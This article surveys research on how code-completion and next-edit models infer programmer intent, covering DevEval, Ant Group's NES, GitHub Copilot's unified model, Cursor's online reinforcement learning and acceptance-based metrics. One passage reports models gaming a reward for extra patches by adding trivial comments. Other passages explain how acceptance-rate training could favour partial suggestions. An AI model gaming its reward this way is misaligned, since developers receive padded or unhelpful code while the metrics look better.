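| Model | DevEval pass@1, code only | DevEval pass@1, docstring first, no training | DevEval pass@1, trained on the steps | ComplexCodeEval similarity, code only | ComplexCodeEval similarity, trained on the steps |
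|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 17.51 | 17.56 | 26.34 | 32.86 | 36.97 |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 18.99 | 19.32 | 27.81 | 34.71 | 38.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion | 21.29 | 20.97 | 29.48 | 35.29 | 40.40 |

To find out where the gain came from, Li and colleagues trained the smallest CodeLlama model on reduced versions of the data. Training on docstrings and code without any reasoning gave a pass@1 of 19.74%, about two points above the untrained model. Adding reasoning about names gave 23.86%, adding reasoning about the preceding code gave 25.10%, and adding both gave 26.34%. The two kinds of clue overlap, since either one provides most of the benefit. They would differ more in the billing file, because only the preceding code mentions cancelled orders.

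The skill partly carried over to Java, where the two larger models, trained only on Python, also wrote code somewhat closer to the original. When the small CodeLlama model wrote the docstring and a bigger model wrote the code, pass@1 rose from 29.56% to 34.66% for GPT-4o and from 30.88% to 35.66% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Without CodeLlama's docstrings, o3-mini was only about one point better than GPT-4o, so general reasoning ability did not by itself make a model much better at inferring purpose. Li and colleagues also describe a version in which the developer picks one of several candidate docstrings.

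### Poor inference or missing information

A docstring may improve a completion because the model missed clues in the rest of its input or because there were none. If `count_due` is in the prompt and the model still writes a plain sum, it underweighted or ignored a clue. If nothing in the prompt hints at the rule, a plain sum is a reasonable guess.

Li and colleagues show that poor inference accounts for a considerable part of the gap. Given the same input as the untrained models, their trained models closed 55% to 63% of the distance to the score with the true docstring. About a quarter of the smallest model's gain came from training without reasoning, which may have improved its coding in general. The remaining gap of five to seven points could be due to missing information or still-imperfect inference.

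Some of the information was missing only because of the experiment's design. The models saw none of the code below the function, which is normally available in completion, as Wang and colleagues point out in *CARET*. In the billing file, that code would have included the clues in `send_invoice`. Adding code from other files raised the untrained models' pass@1 by only 0.5 to 1.5 points, but the search may have picked the wrong files. *SpecAgent* (2025) describes a function from a Python library that had to insert a result at the position given by the parameter `result_index`. The project contained information on how to use this parameter, but the search supplied no example, and the model ignored the parameter.

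In *RepoST* (2025), nine computer science students solved 81.5% of 27 functions using the same context as the models. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models, passed 39.5% on the full benchmark. This gap is weaker evidence of poor inference by the models than it looks, because the students could submit repeatedly and probably learned something about what the tests required from later submissions. On their first submission, they solved only a third of the functions, which is no better than GPT-4o's single attempt. One reason the students failed was that the context didn't fully reveal a function's intent.

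*RepoST* also tested docstrings of different quality. Among functions that already had a docstring, GPT-4o passed the tests for 39.55% with the docstring removed, 42.37% with the original and 61.02% with one that GPT-4o had written after seeing the finished function. The new docstrings averaged 131 tokens and the originals 37. Much of what the tests checked was therefore missing from both the surrounding code and the programmers' docstrings. The comparison probably overstates how much intent was missing, because a long description of finished code may also reveal how to write it.

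The difference in docstring quality may also explain why Rahman and colleagues found hardly any gain from docstrings in public Python classes, while the models in Li and colleagues' first comparison gained 13 to 15 points.

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 completion tasks designed to be solvable from the code before and after the gap. The task types were chosen by analysing more than a billion interactions with completion tools. Three language models wrote the code, and two people reviewed each task. One category tests whether a model can infer business logic. In one of its tasks, the model must write a method that resumes a paused subscription. The surrounding code shows that the method should check the subscription's state, respect a waiting period, and use an existing helper to log the change.

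In this category, pass@1 was 55.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 49.9% for Llama 4 Maverick, 40.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 37.6% for GPT-5.5. Newer models probably do better, but these were among the strongest available in spring 2026, and they failed about half of the tasks or more although the clues were there. Some failures may have other causes. Answers were limited to 800 tokens, which would have cut some short if hidden reasoning counted towards the limit. Kumarappan and colleagues also asked for hidden tests of edge cases that no comment mentions, at least in their published example instructions, and even a careful programmer might miss some of these.

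Researchers working on coding agents are trying to separate the two causes more systematically. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the same projects with more or less of the requirements stated. When the requirements were vague and the agents could question a simulated user, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing details than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower overall, so finding out what someone wants and building it are partly separate skills. *TestJack* (2026), a method for checking benchmarks, classifies a requirement that the description never mentions as inferable if most of the tested models meet it, and as ambiguous if most skip it. The ambiguous class can include clear requirements that the models misread in the same way. For example, if most models wrote JSON for `serialize_data`, the method could not determine whether the version tag was too weak a clue or the models had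 overlooked it.

Some requirements are impossible to infer. One of Haing and colleagues' problems asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case. The hidden requirement was to reverse the text if it contained no letters, and every solution that Claude and GPT-4.1 wrote missed it. Another problem had a hidden requirement that a number's prime factors come in ascending order. All the solutions met it, because the usual way of finding the factors produces them in that order. Unstated requirements are easy to meet when they match common practice. The rule about cancelled orders is common enough to be a plausible guess, but not so common that a model can rely on it without evidence from the file.

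### The delay that reasoning adds

A model that writes out its reasoning takes longer to produce a suggestion. Li and colleagues timed the smallest CodeLlama model on a fast graphics processor, with prompts of about 3,200 tokens.

| Method | Tokens written | Seconds per function |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 142 | 0.61 |
| Docstring, then code | 264 | 1.05 |
| Reasoning, docstring, then code | 385 | 1.44 |

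Li and colleagues consider 1.44 seconds acceptable, but it is almost three times JetBrains' target of 500 milliseconds. A request to a remote server adds time, which *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) sets at 200 milliseconds in its simulations. However, the trained 7-billion-parameter model with reasoning took about as long as the 16-billion-parameter model without it, and passed 26.34% of the DevEval tasks against 21.29%.

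Brief reasoning may be enough for short completions. Dai and colleagues trained models to think briefly about the programmer's intent before completing a single line. The reasoning averaged 20 tokens and added less than 25 milliseconds on average, and never more than 145. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model exactly reproduced 35.93% of the original Python lines, up from 19.97%, and 42.47% of the Java lines, up from 26.80%. A plainer version of the same kind of training reached 35.13% and 37.50%, so the parts designed for intent and project context added only about 0.8 percentage points in Python and five in Java.

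Dai and colleagues reward a model for inferring the intent correctly by comparing the identifiers (names of variables, functions and the like) in its answer with those in the original code. This is a loose measure of intent. The plain sum for `total_due` shares four of the five identifiers in the filtered version (`sum`, `order`, `amount` and `orders`, but not `status`) and would score 0.89 out of 1. A version that added up only the cancelled orders would score 1, because it uses the same identifiers with the opposite condition. The training also rewards closeness to the original text, but reversing the condition would change only one character.

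An editor could adapt the amount of reasoning to the situation. A few tokens of reasoning may be enough to finish a line, where the programmer has already made most of the decisions. Longer reasoning makes more sense after `def total_due(orders):`, when the body is empty and a wrong guess about purpose affects the whole function. GitLab already treats an empty function as a reason to switch to a larger, slower model.

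## Inferring the next change from recent edits

Suppose the billing file already contains both functions, and only one of them skips cancelled orders:

```python
def count_due(orders):
    return sum(1 for order in orders
               if order.status != "cancelled")

def total_due(orders):
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders)
```

This text alone doesn't show whether the difference is a mistake, because a shop could charge for cancelled orders and still leave them out of the count. The programmer's last edit is much better evidence. If they added the condition to `count_due` ten seconds ago, they will probably add it to `total_due` next. If they have just removed it from `total_due`, the file's text is the same, but adding the condition back would undo their work.

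Suppose 100 programmers have this file open. Of these, 40 have just added the condition to `count_due`, and 30 of those 40 want to add it to `total_due` next. The other 70 programmers don't want to change either function. A model that receives only the file does best by suggesting nothing, which is right for 70 programmers. A model that also receives the last edit can suggest the condition to the 40 and nothing to the other 60, which is right for 90.

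### From one edit to the next

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, uses this evidence to offer next edit suggestions to more than 20,000 of its developers. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who describe the system in *NES*, named it after the general term. It works in a loop:

1. Record the edits. The editor continuously compares the lines the programmer is changing with their earlier version. It merges overlapping changes, so a condition typed one character at a time becomes a single edit.
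2. Predict the place. One model reads the code and the recent edits and returns the line where the next change belongs. The programmer can press Tab to jump there.
3. Predict the change. A second model receives the same input plus the chosen line and writes the new code.
4. Show the change. The programmer accepts it with Tab or keeps editing by hand.
5. Update the history. The programmer's action becomes the latest edit, and the loop starts again.

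The history reaches the models as a diff with a number on every line, which gives the exact position of each change. After the edit to `count_due`, it would look like this:

```
1  def count_due(orders):
2-     return len(orders)
2+     return sum(1 for order in orders
3+                if order.status != "cancelled")
```

In Chen, Xiao and colleagues' main example, a developer adds a label for screen readers to the shared definition of a button. The system offers to add the label to one type of button, jumps to the next type and does the same, and finally fills in the label's text, such as "Save Changes", on a page that uses the buttons. The edit history shows the kind of change, but the label's text has to come from the code around the button. Similarly, for `total_due`, the history supplies the condition, and the existing function shows that it belongs inside the `sum`.

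Microsoft also used separate models when it extended Copilot's suggestions to distant parts of a file. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (2026) explain in *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* that each model could specialise and the team could improve the location model without affecting the one that wrote the edits. A disadvantage is that the location model must choose a line before any model has predicted what would change there.

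### Learning from recorded editing sessions

Ant Group made its training data from its own developers' editing sessions. It split each session into steps. At each step, the input was the code and the edits so far, and the correct answer was the developer's next edit. This gave about 60,000 examples for the location model and 200,000 for the edit model, all in TypeScript.

Developers also switch tasks, and a model that learns to connect unrelated edits will make irrelevant suggestions. Ant Group therefore used a language model to check whether the edit in each training example followed from the earlier ones. If it didn't, Ant Group kept the example but made "no change" the correct answer.

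A round of reinforcement learning followed. The location model earned 1 for the right line and −1 for any other. For the edit model, with s as the similarity between its edit and the developer's, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was

- 1 if the two were identical
- 0.5 × s if they differed and s was above 0.5
- −1 otherwise

Partial credit makes sense when a suggestion needs only a small correction. But a version of `total_due` that reverses the condition and adds up only the cancelled orders would probably also score nearly 0.5.

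The table shows results in percent, averaged over 1,000 test cases in each of four languages. In half of the cases the developer next changed something elsewhere, and in the other half the right response was to make no change. The deployed system uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Right place | Correctly stayed put | Exactly the right edit | Correctly left the code alone |
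|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, no extra training | 67.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 6.6 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on recorded edits | 72.6 | 89.4 | 24.6 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 75.6 | 81.6 | 27.7 | 86.3 |

Claude 4, a much larger general model, was fairly good at finding the next place to edit but seldom recognised when no further edit was needed. Most of the small model's gain from training came from learning to recognise this. Reinforcement learning then made it somewhat worse at this but produced more correct edits, a tradeoff Ant Group accepted because its developers need another change more often than not. The company built the test set by the same method as the training data, so the scores probably apply to edits that a language model had already judged predictable.

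The model trained on recorded edits did best when given a history of three edits, writing exactly the right change in 24.6% of cases, compared with 19.9% for one edit and 20.9% for five. Older edits are more likely to belong to a finished task, so a longer history adds irrelevant edits as well as useful ones.

In daily use, suggestions arrive in under 250 milliseconds. Ant Group reports "effective" acceptance rates of 43.44% for edits and 51.55% for jumps, but these are the raw rates multiplied by 1.84, the average number of lines accepted at a time. The raw rates are therefore about 24% and 28%.

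### Learning from finished commits

Few researchers have access to recorded editing sessions. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses commits, the saved sets of changes in a project's history. It treats the last change in a commit as the one to predict and the others as the edit history.

The researchers began with 154,019 public commits in seven languages. They kept those with at least two separate changes of no more than five lines each, all within 80 lines of one another, and excluded commits that deleted code. Read strictly, the rule against deletions would exclude the change to `count_due`, which replaces a line. A language model then removed commits whose changes were unrelated, such as a new version number and a new author's email address. This left 3,211 training examples. For the test, they picked 210 commits by hand from popular projects that were not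 in the training data.

The models had to write out the whole excerpt with the next change made. The table shows the percentage of outputs that changed the right place, that included the correct change, and that were entirely correct.

| Model | Right place | Correct change included | Output identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.0 | 68.6 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2 | 62.4 | 46.7 |
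| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63.8 | 43.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, trained on the task | 73.8 | 52.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained on the task | 64.8 | 44.3 | 37.6 |

All the models found the location of the next change more often than they wrote the right change. The general models often made the right change along with others the developer hadn't made, and the trained models rarely did. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably score higher.

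Instruction tuning makes models worse at filling gaps, but it did no obvious harm when predicting the next edit. After the same training on this task, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced exactly the expected output in 42.4% of cases, compared with 37.6% for the base model. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model how descriptions relate to edits, which helps it infer what the programmer intends.

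Commits don't record the order in which a programmer made the changes, so Lu and colleagues assumed that people work from top to bottom. If a programmer fixed `total_due` first and then scrolled up to fix `count_due`, the edits would appear in the data in reverse order. Every example taken from a commit also ends in a change, so the model never learns when to suggest nothing.

GitHub had already run into problems from these gaps when it trained Copilot's next edit model. It reports that its first attempt, trained on internal pull requests, performed worse than an ordinary language model. The model tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the programmer was typing, and it often did nothing. Pull requests show code after review, so they leave out the half-written lines and abandoned attempts that occur in an editor. GitHub then recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company,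 and a small, carefully chosen set of these worked better than a larger, less selective one. Lu and colleagues' models may have avoided these problems only because they were also tested on finished commits.

### Copilot's patches

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes the three models behind Copilot's earlier suggestions, each of which had its own output format. The completion model returned text to add at the cursor. The nearby-edit model rewrote a window from two lines above the cursor to five lines below it, including unchanged lines. The distant-edit model returned a line number, and the editor called the nearby-edit model again at that line. A single suggestion could take four calls in a row.

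The unified model that replaced them writes all three kinds of change as patches. Below the file and line number, each patch lists at least one line to delete and then any lines to add. After the edit to `count_due`, its answer could be:

```
/shop/billing.py:5
-    return sum(order.amount for order in orders)
+    return sum(order.amount for order in orders
+               if order.status != "cancelled")
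/shop/billing.py:10
-    print(f"{number} orders, {total:.2f} to pay")
+    print(f"{number} active orders, {total:.2f} to pay")
```

The editor shows the first patch and stores the second. When the programmer accepts the first, the editor can show the second without calling the model again. To insert a line, the model deletes an existing line and writes it back together with the new one. Microsoft found that requiring a deleted line made the model less likely to get the line number wrong by one.

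Putting every kind of change in one format also lets the model choose between them. In Visual Studio Code's penguin example, the model replaced `Fa` with `Fish` instead of continuing it. This was presumably because the program has a `Penguin` class but none for what penguins eat, and its function `feed_penguin(penguin, fish)` receives the fish as a string, "silverfish". The old completion model suggested `FastingPenguin` because it could only continue the text, which ruled out any name that didn't start with `Fa`.

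This ability can also produce unwanted corrections. A programmer who did want `FastingPenguin` would see a suggestion to delete a letter they had typed on purpose. Microsoft chose the example to illustrate the benefit, and it doesn't show how often the model's corrections are right.

### Making examples with several edits

A model that returns a list of patches has to learn when to end the list. Microsoft's existing data consisted mostly of single edits, and models trained on it tended to stop after the first patch. The team therefore used two methods to make longer examples from shorter ones.

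Pseudolabelling adds predicted edits to the correct answer in a recorded example. The example might have the change to `count_due` as its history and the change to `total_due` as its correct answer. The team adds the change to `total_due` to the history and has its strongest model predict the next edit, perhaps the same condition in another function, `average_due`. If the prediction is a valid patch, the team adds it to the answer, which now has two edits. The process repeats until the model suggests nothing, produces an invalid patch or reaches ten patches.

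Edit history playback moves the latest edit from an example's history to the front of its answer. In the same example, the answer becomes the change to `count_due` followed by the change to `total_due`. An LLM judge keeps the added edit only if it serves the same purpose as the original answer or follows logically from the remaining history.

Pseudolabelling can pass on the older model's mistakes. Playback avoids this by using only edits that people made, but it can train the model to guess a rule before the programmer has given any sign of it. For example, the change to `count_due` serves the same purpose as the change to `total_due`, so the judge could keep it even if nothing earlier in the history hinted at cancelled orders. Microsoft filtered the finished examples for quality, including how well they fitted the edit history, which should remove some of these cases.

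The first round of training used 17,454 examples. Converted single-edit data and the new longer examples contributed 8,447 each, and the rest were repaired versions of invalid patches. In 45% of all examples, the correct answer was no edit. Reinforcement learning then used 65,914 examples, and a final stage added tens of thousands of ordinary completions. The team aimed for about 1.3 patches per response because models that wrote more patches also wrote more invalid ones.

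The finished model correctly filled 93.7% of single-line gaps and 82.3% of multi-line gaps in a version of HumanEval with code removed from the middle of functions. It avoided 89.1% of the suggestions that Microsoft's staff had marked as undesirable in one set of recorded editing situations, and earned 61% of the available points where a suggestion was wanted. In trials with Copilot users, it displayed suggestions 11% faster than the two models it replaced, with no statistically reliable change in how much accepted text users kept. Ant Group, Lu and colleagues, and Microsoft used different tests, so the three systems can't be ranked by their scores.

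### Continuing a pattern too far

The billing file might also contain `audit_total`, which has to include every order. After the programmer adds the condition to `count_due`, `total_due` and `average_due`, the model has three examples of the pattern but no indication of where it should stop. If the model suggests filtering `audit_total` too, the suggestion would look like the earlier correct ones, and by then the programmer may be pressing Tab without reading closely.

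Accepted suggestions can also make the evidence of intent look stronger than it is. The programmer may have written only the first condition and accepted suggestions for the other two. Ant Group's and Copilot's formats both present the history as a plain diff, which looks the same whether the programmer typed an edit or accepted it, so the model treats its own earlier suggestions as further signs of what the programmer wants.

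Microsoft had a related problem with its distant-edit model, which it trained by replaying recorded sessions and turning every cursor movement into an example. Staff who tried the model found that it jumped too readily, even when the location it predicted was roughly right. Duvvur and colleagues attribute this to too few examples in which the cursor should stay where it is, such as when the programmer is halfway through typing a name. Adding such examples made the model more accurate at both jumping and staying put.

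When Ant Group raised the share of training examples that called for no change from 10% to 60%, its edit model correctly left code alone more often (96.5% of cases, up from 89.1%) but wrote exactly the right edit less often (17.3%, down from 22.1%). Ant Group settled on 20%. Rewarding a model for longer answers doesn't help either. When Microsoft rewarded extra patches, some models earned the reward by adding trivial comments.

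### Inserting the right text in the wrong place

Instead of changing each `sum`, the programmer might add a line at the top of each function:

```python
def total_due(orders):
    orders = [o for o in orders if o.status != "cancelled"]
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders)
```

If the model puts the new line one position too low, after `return`, Python never runs it. The function raises no error and still charges for cancelled orders, although the code now appears to handle them.

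Microsoft's team saw this kind of mistake often enough to name it "insertion pattern propagation". The model repeated an insertion several times in one response, each time with the right content but one or a few lines away from where it belonged. In the team's example, the programmer adds a `password` field after `email`, and the model puts the next `password` field before `email`.

The usual tests also missed the error. Two versions of the model had met all the team's numerical criteria, including those from user trials, before internal testing found misplaced insertions and duplicated code. The team then created 19 test cases for known failures. It had only 355 corrected examples of misplaced insertions, and ordinary training on them made no noticeable difference. It then repeated them many times during reinforcement learning and added a separate grader for this error. During the stage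 that introduced these measures, the share of correct placements on the training examples rose from 73.2% to 76.9%.

Duplicated code was harder to remove. Every version of the final model that the team evaluated failed one of the 19 cases by repeating existing code. Microsoft judged the effect to be limited and released the model anyway.

### Restoring deleted text

Deleting code also conveys intent, but it leaves no trace in the file, so a model needs the edit history to tell a deliberate deletion from a gap to fill. Suppose the company decides to charge for cancelled orders after all, and the programmer removes the condition from `total_due`. The neighbouring `count_due` still has it, so the surrounding code suggests putting it back. Fill-in-the-middle training may add to this tendency, because the missing code in its examples always belongs in the file.

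Microsoft's prompt tells the model to avoid undoing the programmer's last change unless it contains obvious typos or errors. The model could still undo a deletion under this exception, since a `total_due` that no longer matches `count_due` can easily look like an error. The instruction also covers only the last change, so it no longer applies to the deletion if the programmer has since edited something else.

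There is little evidence that this happens in practice. In an internal survey, 16 people who had used the unified model for a week described problems or improvements they wanted, and one reported suggestions that restored deleted text. Two others said suggestions they expected were missing, including when they repeated an edit while moving up through a file. Someone who fixes `total_due` and then scrolls up to fix `count_due` could get less help than someone who makes the same two changes from top to bottom.

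## Accepted and dismissed suggestions as evidence of intent

If the ghost text offers a plain sum for `total_due` and the programmer presses Escape, the dismissal is evidence, absent from the file itself, that the suggestion was probably wrong. A single dismissal is weak evidence, but companies that make completion tools collect such responses from many users and train their models on them. However, programmers also accept and dismiss suggestions for reasons unrelated to whether the suggestion matched their intent.

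### What each response can hide

According to GitHub, programmers can accept a Copilot suggestion in full or in part, dismiss it or ignore it. They can then keep or delete the text they accepted. Each of these responses has an obvious interpretation but can also be misread in at least one way.

| Response | Obvious reading | How it could mislead for `total_due` |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The suggestion is right | The programmer saw a plausible sum and missed that the condition was absent |
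| Dismiss | The suggestion is wrong | The right function appeared while the programmer was still reading `count_due` |
| Ignore | The suggestion is no use | The programmer had already started typing the same line |
| Keep | The suggestion was right and useful | No customer with a cancelled order has received an invoice yet |
| Delete | The suggestion was wrong after all | The programmer moved a correct condition into a helper function |

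Ignored suggestions are very common and the hardest to interpret. Before Microsoft introduced its unified model, Copilot users explicitly dismissed only 2.41% of ghost text and 6.89% of other suggestions. Most unaccepted suggestions therefore produce no clear refusal. Microsoft counts ignored suggestions separately from dismissed ones, but other tools combine them. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified open-source completion tool that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes any other edit. A programmer who likes the suggestion but types it out by hand would count as rejecting it.

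What programmers are thinking about also affects whether they accept a suggestion. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) used data from 21 programmers that included their state of mind during the session. Adding this information significantly improved predictions of acceptance, but an editor doesn't normally have it.

### From acceptance rate to retained text

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) found that acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive Copilot users felt than other measures, including how often accepted suggestions stayed in the code unchanged. They supported using it for coarse monitoring. But programmers can feel productive while accepting code that doesn't do what they meant.

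Acceptance rate works less well as a training target. *When to Show a Suggestion?* reports that using acceptance to choose between suggestions could favour partial completions over complete code. For example, suppose again that 72 of 100 programmers editing the billing file want to leave out cancelled orders, 28 want the plain sum, and all accept whatever fits their intent. The complete filtered line has an acceptance rate of 72%. The fragment `return sum(order.amount for order in orders` fits both intents, so all 100 programmers accept it. A model trained to maximise acceptance would do best by stopping just before the decision about cancelled orders.

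Accepted and retained characters (ARC) gives more credit to complete suggestions. Microsoft adds up the characters that each user accepted and had not reverted after 30 seconds or after 5 minutes, caps each user's total at 35,000, and averages over users. In the example, the 43-character fragment scores 43 per programmer. The filtered line has 75 characters and scores 0.72 × 75 = 54, so making the decision scores higher on ARC even though 28 programmers would not want the result.

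GitHub, which had moved away from tuning Copilot for acceptance rate alone, reported in October 2025 that its new completion model gave 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate, with 35% less delay. Accepted and retained characters rose more than the acceptance rate, which suggests that the gain came partly from longer suggestions or from programmers deleting less of what they accepted, but these figures don't separate the two.

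ARC measures volume, so a model can raise it by writing more, even if programmers keep the same share of what they accept. For code written by agents, VS Code's *How Prompt Tuning Improved GPT-5.5 in VS Code* (2026) instead measures the share of all the characters the model wrote that are still in the file after 10 minutes. Neither measure shows whether the code did what the programmer meant. If a programmer accepts the plain sum and adds the condition a minute later, all 44 original characters may still be in place, and the suggestion counts as fully kept even though the function was wrong.

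A programmer's correction is better evidence of intent than an acceptance, because it shows what they wanted instead. Developers at the editor maker Zed have considered comparing predictions with the code that a programmer eventually settles on, but nobody may have been able to predict that code at the time. A summary of a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a way to filter out such cases. A large model makes ten predictions from the original context, and if one comes close to the final code, the context probably contained enough information to predict it. Filtering 100,000 examples this way takes a million requests, which the speaker, Kunkle, called prohibitively expensive. A smaller model trained on the large model's predictions could do this more cheaply.

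### Cursor's training on acceptances

Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, directly on users' responses. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

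0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the probability that the developer accepts the suggestion, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make suggestions only above that threshold. Cursor can move the threshold by changing the rewards for accepted and dismissed suggestions. The reward it actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

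This kind of reinforcement learning needs user responses to the current version of the model, because older versions made a different mix of suggestions. Cursor therefore releases new versions to users throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures come from the same comparison, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Cursor doesn't report whether the accepted code was correct.

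This gap matters because the reward treats every acceptance as a success. If a hurried programmer accepts the plain sum and later charges customers for cancelled orders, the suggestion still receives 0.75. A dismissed suggestion receives -0.25, although it did far less harm. The 25% threshold is also low for a function that handles money. If 28 of 100 programmers wanted the plain sum, showing it would still maximize the expected reward unless the model had a better suggestion.

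Since 24 April 2026, GitHub may also train on data from individual Copilot subscribers unless they opt out, including suggestions they accepted or modified and the surrounding code, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub jumps on the bandwagon and will use your data to train AI* (2026). GitHub exempts business, enterprise, student and teacher accounts, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. The new evidence will therefore come mostly from people with personal subscriptions, whose habits may differ from those of developers on a company team.

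### Copilot's reward

Microsoft doesn't reward Copilot's unified model directly for acceptances. An LLM judge, a general-purpose reasoning model, grades each answer during reinforcement learning. The final reward is 0 or 1, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* sets out how the grader arrives at it:

1. If the correct response in the training example is no edit, an empty answer earns 1 and any edit earns 0.
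2. If the example contains an edit but the model suggests nothing, a separate version of the judge decides whether silence was reasonable. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 passes.
3. If both contain edits, the judge scores the model's answer on 14 criteria, which include correctness, necessity, and fit with the programmer's intent and edit history. A score of at least 0.8 passes.
4. Software checks can still set the reward to 0, for example if the code compiled before the edit but no longer does.

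In the third step, the judge treats the recorded edit as one example of a good answer, so the model can pass with a different one. A loop that skips cancelled orders could earn a reward of 1 even if the original programmer put the condition inside `sum`. This avoids a weakness of rewards based on text similarity, which can score a reversed condition almost as highly as the right one.

The model writes eight answers to each training example, and training compares each answer's reward with a baseline calculated from those answers. If the baseline is the average and four of the eight pass, a passing answer gets +0.5 and a failing one gets −0.5. Microsoft leaves out examples that the model almost always passes or fails because they give little guidance on which answers to prefer.

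Users' behaviour affects the reward indirectly, through the judge's instructions. Microsoft ran the judge on recorded suggestions that programmers had accepted or rejected, then had a coding agent revise the instructions using a sample of the judge's right and wrong verdicts. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer good suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer bad ones. These figures come from the same recordings that guided the revisions, so the improvement on new cases may be smaller.

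The judge can grade any answer, whereas acceptances exist only for suggestions that a user has seen. Its criteria can also penalize a suggestion with an error that a programmer would miss and accept. But Microsoft relies on the judge to infer what the programmer meant, and it didn't test how much the results depend on the judge's strength.

### The online experiments

Microsoft then tested its models on Copilot users. In each experiment, it randomly assigned a small share of VS Code users to the new version or the existing one, usually for 7 to 14 days, and compared per-user averages.

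Microsoft first tried to replace the separate completion model by having the model for nearby and distant edits handle completion as well, without extra training, but accepted suggestions fell by 22.45% and ARC at 30 seconds by 18.99%. One suspected cause was that suggestions were too short, so programmers accepted a promising start and later rewrote it. Microsoft added longer examples and a second judge that fails incomplete code, such as a function's first line without the body that the example contains. In an offline test, the average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters.

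The table shows the final model's results as percentage changes, with margins of error at 95% confidence. The first two rows compare the final model with the older pair of models. The last row compares two groups that both used the final model.

| What changed | Accepted | Dismissed | ARC at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model only | +2.92 ± 7.50 | +12.24 ± 12.20 | −13.27 ± 7.45 |
| New model and changes to the editor | +4.43 ± 7.41 | −10.06 ± 9.85 | −3.25 ± 5.67 |
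| Same model, but the editor stops showing ignored suggestions again | −1.53 ± 5.91 | −22.40 ± 8.87 | +1.41 ± 5.77 |

On its own, the new model was faster, but users dismissed more suggestions and kept less text. With four changes to the editor, dismissals fell and the loss of retained text was no longer statistically significant. Microsoft released the version with these changes, which VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) announces for paid Copilot users.

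One of these changes accounts for much of the difference in dismissals. When a programmer ignored ghost text and moved the cursor, the editor sometimes showed the same suggestion again as an edit to existing code. Removing these repeats cut dismissals by 22.40%, with no significant change in accepted suggestions or ARC. Many dismissals had therefore been caused by the repetition, and training a model to avoid them would have penalized it for code that was dismissed because it was shown twice.

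Acceptance also depends on how and when a suggestion appears. When Microsoft stopped the editor from showing the first part of a suggestion before the rest arrived, users accepted 10.22% fewer suggestions from the same model. In another test, suggestions took 11.44% longer to appear and users accepted 7.87% fewer.

The 10.06% fall in dismissals (p = 0.0453) is less certain than it looks because Microsoft measured 12 outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. Neither the fall in dismissals nor the 12.24% rise from the model alone (p = 0.0492) meets this stricter threshold, but the model's loss of retained text at 30 seconds (p = 0.0005) and the effect of not repeating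 ignored suggestions do. The correction doesn't account for the 24 candidate models that Microsoft tried over the whole project.

In September 2026, Visual Studio Code described the outcome as "measurable improvements in user satisfaction", but the evidence in the technical report is more modest. In an internal survey sent to about 200 active users, 3 of the 25 respondents noticed better suggestions and 22 noticed no difference.

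### Why offline scores predicted so little

Testing a model on users is slow and exposes them to its mistakes, so Microsoft first scored candidate models on recorded or artificial tasks. It then checked across 20 candidates whether these scores predicted users' behaviour. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two measures rank the candidates in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship. The earlier candidates handled only nearby and distant edits, and the later ones also completed code.

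| Offline score | Behaviour of users | Earlier candidates | Later candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for wanted suggestions in replayed sessions | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Points for wanted suggestions in replayed sessions | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Multi-line gaps filled correctly | ARC at 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Number of times the model suggested nothing | ARC at 30 seconds | 0.24 | −0.31 |
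| Ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |

None of these correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. The first offline score seems to reflect how often a model makes suggestions, because models that scored higher on it also tended to get more dismissals. Accuracy at filling gaps was only weakly related to ARC, probably because correct code can still be unwanted when it is suggested, and because ARC also depends on length.

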